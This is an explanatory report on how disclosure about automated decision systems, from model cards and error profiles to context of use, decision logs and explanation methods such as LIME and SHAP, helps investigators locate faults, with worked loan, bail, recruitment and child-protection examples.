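The objective is the easiest thing to disclose, and it can reveal a fault that the code and parameters would not, as with the health-care model that predicted spending instead of illness. But an organisation may state its aim and leave out the target variable. CNAF describes its model as a tool for paying people the right amount by correcting errors, limiting overpayments and finding money that the agency owes to recipients. Several models would fit this aim. One might predict only overpayments, while another might predict errors in both directions and give more weight to large ones. These models would select different households, so an investigator has to ask which recorded quantity the model predicts and how the developers weighted the different kinds of error.

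### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers have proposed standard documents so that outsiders don't have to negotiate for each fact separately. In 2021 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a *datasheet*, as electronic components do. A datasheet covers the motivation for the dataset, its composition, how people collected, processed and labelled it, its intended and unsuitable uses, and how its owners distribute and maintain it (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The template includes questions such as who paid for the dataset and whether anyone has already used it (*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, 2025). Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019. It summarises a model's intended use, evaluation conditions, performance and limitations (*MetaGAI*, 2026).

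A complete pair would answer many of the investigator's questions about the target, the training data and the tests, but most are far from complete. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had people read the cards of 500 popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. All of the models classify a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. About 68 percent of the cards had no information on the training data, and 96 percent had none on bias, risks and limitations.

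A much larger survey produced similar results. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a software tool to extract the documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models. The tool found datasets for 39 percent of them, technical limitations for 17 percent and an assessment of safety risks for 10 percent. It found no statement of intended use for any model, probably because it failed to detect them, since Kadasi and colleagues found such statements when they read cards by hand. More worryingly, nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text, a problem that a check that only counts completed fields would have missed.

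Developers seem to document what helps others use their work and leave out much of what would help someone find a fault in it. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the model's architecture and evaluation metrics in over 90 percent, while over 80 percent had nothing on interpretability. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023). The documentation for 95 percent described tasks that people had already used the data for, but only 19 percent included the collection period and 2 percent listed uses to avoid.

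Disclosure is no better for large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data were among the most opaque subjects. The fall is partly due to changed indicators and added companies, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. IBM scored 95, which suggests that the low scores elsewhere mostly reflect companies' priorities.

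Legal duties had done little to increase disclosure by January 2026. EU law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, but enforcement began only in August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four documents labelled as such summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The paper also assessed a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Where the template asked whether the company had used public data, the file stated that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

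Few of these models make decisions about people by themselves, so the figures describe what developers usually disclose more than the documents a bank or benefits office receives. Medical software is a closer comparison. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The size of the training sample was missing for 53.3 percent and demographic information for 95.5 percent. Reporting may be improving slowly, but it is still very limited for products that had to pass a regulator. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5 percent of summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity.

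### Validation results and version history

If the test cases were also in the training data, a good validation result may only show that the model has memorized them. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported.

A model's score also depends on the data it is tested on. Kadasi and colleagues ran their 500 models on 1,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit. The scores on the models' cards averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores on the Reddit comments averaged 0.41. Their claim that about 88 percent of developers overstated performance goes too far, because they tested the models on other datasets and mostly didn't know which data the developers had used. The people who labelled the Reddit comments also disagreed fairly often about the right answer, so part of the drop may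 come from the labels. A score without a description of the test data is therefore nearly uninformative, but the drop doesn't show that the developers were dishonest.

Sometimes even full access to a system's software cannot show whether its outputs are right, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (Kanellopoulos, 2018) assesses a system that a large financial institution had built to sort customers by digital literacy. The institution had no customers whose literacy it already knew, so it could not tell whether the groups were right.

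A system can also pass an accuracy test without achieving its purpose. A program may agree with expert radiologists about what a scan shows without making any patient healthier. One review of American medical devices gives its main result in the title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

All of this evidence applies to a particular version of the system. An investigator can use a version history to see whether a sudden rise in refusals coincided with an update, and to identify which code and parameters to request for an old decision. The history cannot show that the update caused the rise, because the applicants or the bank's thresholds may have changed in the same month.

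The French case shows why the version matters. Five days after CNAF published its new code, it was still defending the secrecy of the version the lawsuit challenges, according to a court brief by La Quadrature du Net (2026). Households the earlier model selected can't use the new code to check what happened to them.

The new scores are also complicated. In March 2025, France began to pre-fill recipients' income declarations, which changed the data, so the agency built a second model for the period after the reform. Minutes from CNAF's ethics committee (2025) describe a plan to run the two models together from January 2026 to March 2027 and combine them in each monthly score, in proportion to the time each covers. Reproducing a household's score from June 2026 therefore requires both models and that month's proportions.

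### The error profile

Developers often summarise validation in one figure, such as 90 percent accuracy. An *error profile* is more informative because it shows how many of the wrong decisions are refusals and how many are approvals, and how they are distributed across groups. It is calculated from a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the decisions with the right answers.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) calls a decision positive if it benefits the person it concerns. In medicine, a positive test usually means bad news, so "false positive" can refer to opposite mistakes in different reports. "Wrongful refusal" and "wrongful approval" are harder to misread.

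Suppose a system assesses two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. In each group, 500 people would repay and should be approved, and 500 would not. The system makes 100 mistakes in each group.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 450 | 50 |
| Group A, would not repay | 50 | 450 |
| Group B, would repay | 410 | 90 |
| Group B, would not repay | 10 | 490 |

Accuracy is the number of right decisions divided by all decisions. It is (450 + 450) / 1,000 for group A and (410 + 490) / 1,000 for group B, or 90 percent for both. But the system wrongly refuses 50 of the 500 good borrowers in group A, or 10 percent, and 90 of the 500 in group B, or 18 percent. It wrongly approves 10 percent of the bad borrowers in group A and 2 percent in group B.

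How bad this is depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A wrongful approval can also harm the borrower, who ends up with a debt she can't pay. For food aid, Cofone and Strandburg argue that refusing a family in need is almost certainly worse than helping one that isn't, so an agency that can't avoid mistakes should prefer wrongful approvals. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, became notorious for the same kind of imbalance. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

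Readers can compare the groups only if a disclosure states how many people in each would and would not repay, as well as the number of mistakes. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people in group B would repay, instead of 500. The 90 wrongful refusals are then 10 percent of those who would repay, and the 10 wrongful approvals are 10 percent of the other 100. Both rates now equal those of group A, although the mistakes still divide 90 to 10.

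### Why the profile does not locate the fault

In the original table, the rates do differ, and almost any step of the decision process could be the cause. If the model gives everyone in group B five points too few and the bank refuses people below 60, the decisions will be exactly the same as if the scores were right and the bank refused members of group B below 65. The first fault is in the model or its data and the second is in the bank's rules, but both produce the same confusion matrix.

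An imbalance in a system's errors may be deliberate. Cofone and Strandburg describe a cautious lender that turns away many people who would have repaid to avoid a few who would not. They treat an unexplained imbalance as a clue and a reason to demand a justification, even if the organisation objects on grounds of secrecy. It isn't proof of wrongdoing, because one kind of mistake may be more harmful or more expensive to prevent, or the developer may have had less data on one group.

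An investigator can narrow down the cause by calculating the profile for both the system's recommendations and the final decisions. If the two groups have similar rates in the recommendations but not in the final decisions, the difference arose after the score. If the rates already differ in the recommendations, the investigator can correct the input data for a sample of people, rerun the model and see whether the gap shrinks.

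The calculation also depends on knowing the right answers, but an organisation often has only a proxy for them. COMPAS's developers and critics could count new arrests, but not new crimes. If police overlook offences by one group, its members will appear not to have reoffended, and a model that reproduces this pattern will seem accurate. An error profile of the health-care model would likewise have shown little wrong if errors had been measured against costs.

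In lending, the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the original example, it would see 50 defaults among 500 loans to group A, or 10 percent, and 10 among 420 loans to group B, or 2.4 percent. Lending to group B would look like a success. An alert analyst might suspect from the low default rate that the bank is too strict with group B, but the rate would be even lower, 10 out of 820 or 1.2 percent, in the version where 900 members of the group would repay and the system treats both groups alike.

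Cofone and Strandburg list several ways to approximate the right answers, such as reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or checking how earlier decisions turned out. Thorough review works well for benefits, because an expert can apply the legal rules to people who were refused as well as to those who were paid. It works less well for loans, because a reviewer can't tell from the file whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

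Approving some refused applicants at random can fill this gap, but only roughly. Of the 580 refusals in group B, 90 were wrongful, so if 58 of those applicants were approved at random, about nine would repay. A sample that small could easily contain six or twelve who repay, which would put the estimate for all 580 at 60 or 120 wrongful refusals. An error profile should therefore include the sample size and the source of the right answers.

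## What does disclosure about the context of use add?

A provider can sell the same scoring system to two banks. Suppose both refuse everyone who scores below 60, but the second approves everyone else without having a loan officer read the file. The applicant with 64 points would have got her car loan at the second bank, yet an investigator who compared the software at the two banks would find no difference. The same scoring error can also have different results at each bank. If the model gives 64 points instead of 55 to an applicant who is likely to default, an officer at the first bank may notice, but the second bank would make the loan.

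The US states of Kentucky and Virginia gave judges risk scores in the hope that fewer low-risk offenders would go to jail. The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. According to a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

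Such differences can create a racial gap that nobody could find in the software. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites Megan Stevenson's finding that Kentucky's tool benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within the same county, releases increased similarly for both groups. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

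For example, suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. With the tool, rural judges release 20 more of every 100 defendants and urban judges release 5 more, regardless of the defendant's race. Across both counties, that is 205 more releases among the 1,400 white defendants (14.6 percent of them) and 45 more among the 600 Black defendants (7.5 percent).

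The way an organisation presents a score matters too. An article from the Minneapolis Fed sets out four arrangements: staff get no score, a score, a score with a recommendation, or a binding rule. The economist Alex Albright compared judges' decisions in bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation takes less blame for a mistake. In an earlier draft, Albright also found that judges followed the recommendations to different degrees, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk scores.

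### The framing trap

A fair or accurate model does not guarantee fair or accurate decisions. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the *framing trap*, in which people want a whole process to meet a standard such as fairness but examine only part of it.

A vendor might promise that a court using its thresholds will treat racial groups almost equally. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 600 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow 90 percent of these recommendations in one group and 70 percent in the other, and detain everyone else, they release 540 people from the first group and 420 from the second. The vendor's figures are correct, but the vendor assumed that judges would follow the tool's recommendations.

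Selbst and colleagues describe a related *portability trap*, which is to assume that a tool suited to one setting will suit another. Even if a tool makes the same errors at the same rates in two settings, the harm can differ. If software that screens job applications lets an unsuitable person through, the employer loses an hour on an interview, but a wrongly rejected candidate loses the chance at the job. In a bail hearing, the more serious mistake may be to wrongly label someone dangerous, because that person may stay in jail. Accuracy can also change from one hospital to the next, as it did with the sepsis model.

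To avoid the framing trap, Brännström and colleagues suggest finding out where a model sits in the decision process, what happens to its output, how it gets its inputs, and where those inputs originate. In the recruitment tool they studied, software scored candidates' written answers without seeing their names. If candidates had to write in a language some of them spoke poorly, their answers could still reveal something about their background. A language setting partly addressed this problem, but a reviewer who looked only at the scoring model would not have known the problem existed.

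### Which questions can people answer?

Brännström and colleagues count a system as transparent to someone in a particular role if the information she can access settles her legitimate questions. The information settles a question when it leaves only one possible answer, and partly settles it when it rules out some answers but leaves several.

Finding where a decision went wrong can require knowing both how the process works and what happened in the particular case. Anyone who knew how the recruitment tool worked could tell that it didn't use CVs for scoring, because the developers had excluded them. But either software or a person could score a candidate's answers, and only the record of that candidate's case could show which had done so.

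The framework is deliberately strict about missing information, so a single gap can leave many questions open. Suppose a recruiter can see six factors that feed into a score and knows that something else may also affect it. She cannot conclude that the six factors produced the score, because the hidden factor might have overridden them.

The researchers applied this to a municipality that was considering a commercial recruitment tool. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's representatives for more than ten hours in total, and read the internal guidelines and the provider's compliance documents. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so the researchers could compare the existing process with several ways of changing it.

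For senior posts, the municipality first wrote a profile of the skills it wanted. A recruiter and the hiring manager each graded every CV on a four-point scale, then met to choose a shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed, and the hiring manager made the final choice. The grades were rough, but both people at the meeting had read the CVs themselves and formed their own opinions of the candidates.

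The tool interviewed candidates by chat. It first removed those who didn't meet fixed requirements, then scored each answer separately, using written rules for some questions and language models for others. It then produced a ranked list. For a minority of candidates, outsourced human evaluators did the scoring instead. The provider described this in its documentation, but the results looked the same on the recruiter's screen whether people or the tool had done the scoring.

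The municipality could integrate the tool in three ways:

- **Intake only.** The tool collects applications and applies the fixed requirements. Staff assess everyone who passes.
- **Scoring.** The tool's scores replace the grades from the recruiter and the hiring manager. They still meet to choose a shortlist, but start from the tool's ranking and haven't assessed the candidates themselves.
- **Scoring and shortlisting.** The meeting disappears too. Candidates above a cut-off in the ranking go on to tests and interviews, and the tool rejects the rest without any member of the municipality's staff seeing them.

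The researchers then judged whether people in five roles could answer 24 questions about the process. The table lists eight of the questions. "Via others" means the person would have to rely on somebody else with access.

| Role and question | Existing process, or intake only | Scoring | Scoring and shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: at what step did I drop out? | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable |
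| Candidate: what were the criteria? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Candidate: how did the criteria affect my result? | Answerable via others | Partly, via others | Partly, via others |
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Partly | Partly above the cut-off, blocked below it |
| Hiring manager: can I justify choosing this candidate over the others? | Answerable | Partly | Partly, for candidates above the cut-off |
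| HR manager: which steps use personal data, and can I trace it? | Answerable | Blocked | Blocked |
| Appeals assessor: what was the reason for the decision? | Answerable via others | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: do the records show that staff followed the procedure? | Blocked | Partly | Partly |

Using the tool only for intake changed none of the 24 answers, but using it for scoring changed many. Of the 15 questions that people could fully answer before, directly or through others, only four remained fully answerable. The software was the same for both uses, so no one could have predicted this difference from a document that described only the software.

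The hidden human scoring caused several of the problems. Human evaluators read a candidate's answers in sequence, so an early answer could influence how they judged a later one, whereas the software scored each answer independently. Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeal by a candidate who gave two hostile answers and then sixteen very competent ones, and got low scores for all of them. The assessor can understand the first two scores but not the other sixteen. Those might come from a human evaluator who took offence or from a fault in the model, but the assessor can't see whether a human or the model did the scoring. The candidate is even less likely to ask, because the chat gave her the impression that one AI was listening and judging as she went along.

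The cut-off also prevents recruiters from interviewing a good candidate whom the tool ranked too low, even if they carefully judge the candidates they do interview. Nor can they check whether the tool treated the rejected candidates consistently.

But the existing process was not very transparent. The only records of the reasons for choices at the shortlisting meeting were personal notes and the rough grades, so an appeals assessor could not check whether staff had followed the procedure. The tool would have helped a little, because it stored questions, answers and scores. After the assessment, the municipality introduced routines for logging informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored.

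These changes suggest that the method finds real faults that are fairly easy to repair, but this is a single case. The researchers who built the framework also decided which questions were legitimate and whether people could answer them, so the ratings are best treated as structured expert opinion. One of these researchers co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality hired. The three integrations were scenarios, so the study doesn't show what recruiters or candidates would have found out in practice.

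### Information that people can use

The framework doesn't address whether the person would understand the answer, but some researchers start with that question. Mona Sloane and colleagues proposed *contextual transparency*, which NYU Tandon's *Better transparency* compares to a nutrition label accompanying an automated system's results. The researchers worked with professional recruiters who use LinkedIn Recruiter, a tool that ranks candidates in response to keyword searches. The recruiters checked the results and adjusted their keywords, but complained that they couldn't see enough to recruit for diversity.

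Sloane and colleagues recommend first asking users how they work and what they need to know, then studying the technical system, and finally connecting the information to the outcome people want, such as a more diverse pool of candidates. Part of the label they propose would describe how the tool works in general. Another part would change with each search, so that a recruiter could see whether the results matched what she meant and rewrite the query if they didn't. They suggest using interviews, diaries and controlled comparisons to find out whether the label has any effect.

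This kind of label is for the recruiter, and a rejected candidate would never see it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) is more concerned with the public. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that most work on explaining AI is hard for lay people to understand, covers only the model's inner workings, and gives them no way to change anything. They borrow a distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where the audience can use it. By that standard, a municipality that published its recruitment procedure would do little to help a rejected candidate unless she could also find out what happened to her application and whom to contact about it.

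### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, add "unwitting opacity" to Burrell's three sources of opacity. It arises when the people responsible don't think to record something. The municipality's shortlisting meetings are a good example, since nobody seems to have been hiding anything.

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to make decisions *reviewable*, which means keeping the records needed to check both the process and individual cases. The idea comes from English administrative law, where courts reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether the body reached it properly, and much less whether it was the best one. For instance, they ask whether officials considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether they had the facts right. A judge can check much of this from the data that went in, the output, and what the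 official did with it, without understanding how the model works internally.

Records should begin when an organisation commissions a system. Cobbe and colleagues say it should record the system's aim, why it wanted software, and which earlier process the software replaced. It should also keep its contracts, its impact assessments, and a record of any changes the assessments led to. Its contract with the provider should give it the right to audit the provider or demand records, because it may later need information that only the provider has.

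While building the model, developers should record where the data came from, which measurable quantities they used as substitutes for what they could not measure directly, why they chose them, and which alternatives they rejected. They should also record test results and how they defined success. During operation, the organisation should keep its manuals, staff training materials and instructions, and log individual decisions. When someone investigates the system, the organisation should record the findings, what it changed in response, and what it disclosed to whom.

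Cobbe and colleagues stress that the records must show what actually happened, because day-to-day practice often differs from the written procedure. In an example from Brännström and colleagues, a hiring manager waves his friends through the shortlisting meeting. If the record contained only "passed selection meeting", a reader couldn't distinguish them from the other candidates who passed.

### What a decision log should contain

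Cobbe and colleagues name many things worth recording about a decision but do not prescribe a form. The log below, for the invented car loan, includes those things and the details that were missing in the recruitment case.

| Field | Entry for the loan applicant | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Times of each step | Application complete on 3 March at 10:12, scored at 10:13, officer's decision on 5 March at 15:40 | Missed deadlines, or decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file |
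| Inputs as the system received them, with sources and dates | Income of $30,000 and two years at her address, both from her form; credit file from 3 March | Wrong or outdated data |
| Later changes to inputs | None | Corrections, or attempts to steer the score |
| Versions in force | Model 4.2; thresholds of 60 and 70; January instructions to officers | Effects of an update or a new rule |
| Output and how it arose | 64 points, scored by software | Hidden human scoring |
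| What staff could see | Score, full application and credit file; no recommendation | Influence of the presentation, and chances to catch an error |
| Human action and reason | Officer 17 refused because of two recent job changes | Poor judgement or instructions |
| Errors and exceptions | None | Failed data queries, manual workarounds |
| Result and notice | Refused; letter with reasons sent on 6 March | Reasons that don't match the decision |
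| What happened later | Request to reconsider on 20 March; refusal upheld | Problems with appeals, and outcomes for evaluation |

The officer should write down her reason when she makes the decision. If she has to reconstruct it months later for an appeal, she may remember the case differently or choose a reason that sounds better.

The field for changed inputs is useful because staff sometimes edit the data to get the result they consider just, according to research that Narayanan cites. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes fieldwork by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a police department and a criminal court. Professionals there often resisted algorithmic tools, and where they adopted them, their discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. Someone reading a log that covered only overrides could therefore think that staff had no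 discretion.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything takes a great deal of storage, can expose vulnerable people if the data leak, and may leave an investigator with too much material to search. They recommend access controls and a record of who has looked at the logs. For most organisations, a short list of fields that staff reliably fill in is probably better than a comprehensive list that they fill in inconsistently.

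### What staff do when the score is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow software despite signs that it is wrong, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to disregard it after seeing it make mistakes. Both are hard to test experimentally on real decisions, because researchers can't deliberately show a child-protection worker a false score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault created the conditions for such a test when it caused workers to be shown false scores.

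In August 2016 the county introduced a tool for staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. It used administrative records to estimate how likely each child was to end up in foster care or be the subject of another call, and turned the result into a score from 1 to 20. If any child's foster-care score reached 18, the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation. A worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

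Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares these scores with what the model should have shown, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. The researchers couldn't have recreated the faulty scores afterwards, so the study was possible only because the county had stored what its workers saw and had been open about the fault.

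The tool influenced workers' decisions. They investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases that the correctly calculated score would mark as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

The workers also resisted some of the errors. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The county provided services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the workers had apparently noticed real problems.

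De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly credit two circumstances. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers wondered whether later recruits would do as well. The screen didn't show the inputs behind the score. Showing them might have exposed the fault, or might have convinced workers they no longer needed to check the records.

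The evidence is encouraging but limited. The "correct" score was only the model's prediction from the right inputs, most of the errors were small, and workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than those that were too high. They still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, though some of those families may have warranted investigation for other reasons.

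Good staff can also hide a fault in the software. An auditor who looked only at Allegheny's final decisions would have missed the errors that workers had already corrected. The overrides might have revealed the fault sooner, because workers kept investigating children whose scores suggested low risk.

A newer experiment gives stronger evidence that staff can add something. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in another American county. Teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score for some families but not others, and were always free to make their own decisions. They investigated about as many cases with the tool as without it, but children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent with the tool.

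The workers got this result without investigating high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them time looking up a family's history, and that they paid more attention to what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, although this estimate comes from simulations because the county couldn't legally let the software decide. A monitor who counted only how often staff followed the score might have concluded that the tool was useless.

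Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

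This partly reconciles the results. Overrides are useful when staff know something that the software doesn't and can judge whether it matters, as the call workers in Allegheny could. But the studies also measured different things, and judges may have had aims other than accuracy. Narayanan points out that judges sometimes override a risk score because they consider a young defendant less culpable. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an assessment that rated the evidence on courts as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

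The same review reports that judges in one study followed recommendations 70 percent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of the tool's influence, since the judges may have made most of those decisions anyway. In a randomised trial described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. An organisation that publishes its override rate should therefore also publish what staff decided without the score, what else they could see, and how the overridden cases turned out.

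### Are statistics about the software still useful?

Narayanan comes close to saying that a model's error rates are irrelevant because so much depends on staff and procedures. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have only a tenuous connection with what happens to people, and that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes the decision.

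He also thinks the focus on disparities distracts from worse problems. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance. A program that scored applicants at random could do well in a bias audit, because it would treat every group alike on average. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool got a much higher score by adding a bookshelf to the background. People wrongly accused of welfare fraud have often needed a chance to appeal more than they needed equal error rates.

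Narayanan still sees a use for the statistics. He and his co-authors on a textbook about fairness regard them as diagnostics that can alert people to a discriminatory process, but object to treating them as targets that a model has to meet. He also credits public scrutiny of disparities with several corrections. Amazon scrapped a program that screened job applications after finding that it was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

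The health-care model supports keeping statistical comparisons, since one between Black and white patients with the same score exposed the fault in the model's target. Narayanan's own best example is also statistical, in which Stevenson found out what had happened in Kentucky by comparing release rates by county as well as by race. She needed data on the judges' decisions, which a court that published only its risk tool's error rates would not have provided.

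## How much can an explanation of a single decision show?

Statistics such as bail release rates by county describe many decisions at once, but a person turned down by a bank usually wants to know about her own. An explanation of a single decision connects one person's inputs to one output. If the model is simple enough, people can see that connection in the model itself. Otherwise they need a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces afterwards.

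A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, so researchers ask how *faithful* it is, meaning how closely it matches what produced the output. But even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only how the model turned the inputs it received into its output, not faults elsewhere in the decision process.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least $30,000 and her debts are at most $10,000. The bank refuses an applicant with an income of $25,000 and debts of $12,000.

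Anyone who has the rule can read the explanation directly: she failed both conditions. The same is true of slightly larger models, such as the two-input scoring model described earlier, where income contributed 30 of the applicant's 64 points and her two years at the same address contributed 14. The reader gets the explanation from the model itself, without a separate method, so it is bound to be faithful, but this works only for small models.

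The other three methods only require someone to run the model on chosen inputs and see what comes out.

**LIME**, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the model with a simpler one that is valid only for data similar to the applicant's. The program makes many altered copies of her data and runs the original model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to her actual data. The weights in this sum, called a *local surrogate model*, are the explanation.

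In the example, LIME's output depends on what counts as near. If the copies have incomes from 22 to 28 and debts from 9 to 15, the bank's rule rejects all of them, and the surrogate gives both inputs a weight of zero. If incomes range from 15 to 35 and debts from 2 to 22, the rule approves some copies, so income gets a positive weight and debt a negative one. The zeros are accurate, since no small change would have helped her, but she could easily take them to mean that neither her income nor her debts mattered.

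**Shapley-value attribution** divides the difference between two outputs among the inputs. It is a *feature attribution* method, which means that each input gets a share of the result. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. The best-known version for models is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

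Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have a comparison person's values. The formula therefore gives the change in output when input i switches from the comparison person's value to the applicant's, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be switched one at a time.

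Let the comparison person have an income of 35 and debts of 5, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The comparison person gets 1. If only the income switches to the applicant's 25, the output is 0. If only the debts switch to 12, it is also 0, and it stays at 0 when both switch. With two inputs, both fractions in the formula equal ½, so the share of income is

½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −½.

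The calculation for debt is the same. The two shares add up to −1, the whole difference between approval and refusal.

Raising her income alone would not help the applicant, because her debts would still rule her out, and paying off debt alone would not help either. But from Shapley shares of −½ each, she might conclude that a higher income would solve half of her problem. Suppose a second bank gives half a point for sufficient income and half a point for low debts, approves people with a full point, and sends people with half a point to a loan officer. Her Shapley shares there are also −½ and −½, but a higher income alone would get her application to a loan officer.

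The result also depends on who the applicant is compared with. If the first bank compared her with a refused applicant who had an income of 28 and debts of 5, both shares would be zero. SHAP software usually averages over a sample of people from the training data, which makes the result less arbitrary but harder to interpret. It also has to estimate the shares, because 20 inputs allow more than a million combinations.

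A **counterfactual explanation** shows which changes to the inputs would have changed the result. The program searches for the input closest to the applicant's real data that would still be approved. In this case it finds an income of 30 and debts of 10, so she learns that she must change both.

Often, any of several changes would have reversed the decision. In a variant of the scoring example, the applicant had 58 points and needed 60. Either about $1,700 more income or two more years at her address would have been enough. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs income against time at an address, so whoever designs the search for the smallest change partly decides which explanation the applicant receives.

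| Method | Result for the refused applicant | Easy misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Income is below 30 and debts are above 10 | The limits must be justified |
| LIME with nearby copies | Income 0, debt 0 | Neither input mattered |
| Shapley values | Income −½, debt −½ | Fixing one input solves half the problem |
| Counterfactual | Approval at an income of 30 and debts of 10 | Those are the right targets even if the data are wrong |

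Suppose that 7 thousand of the 12 thousand dollars of debt belong to a namesake whose records the credit bureau mixed up with hers. None of the methods can detect this error, because they all assume that the figure of 12 thousand is correct. With the correct figure of 5 thousand, she would fail only the income condition. The income limit of 30 thousand is itself unjustified if people who earn between 25 and 30 thousand repay as reliably as people who earn slightly more, but only repayment records can show whether they do.

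### Disagreement between methods

LIME's zeros and the Shapley shares of −½ are both correct for the same refusal because the two methods measure different things. People who use these methods at work often see such differences. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

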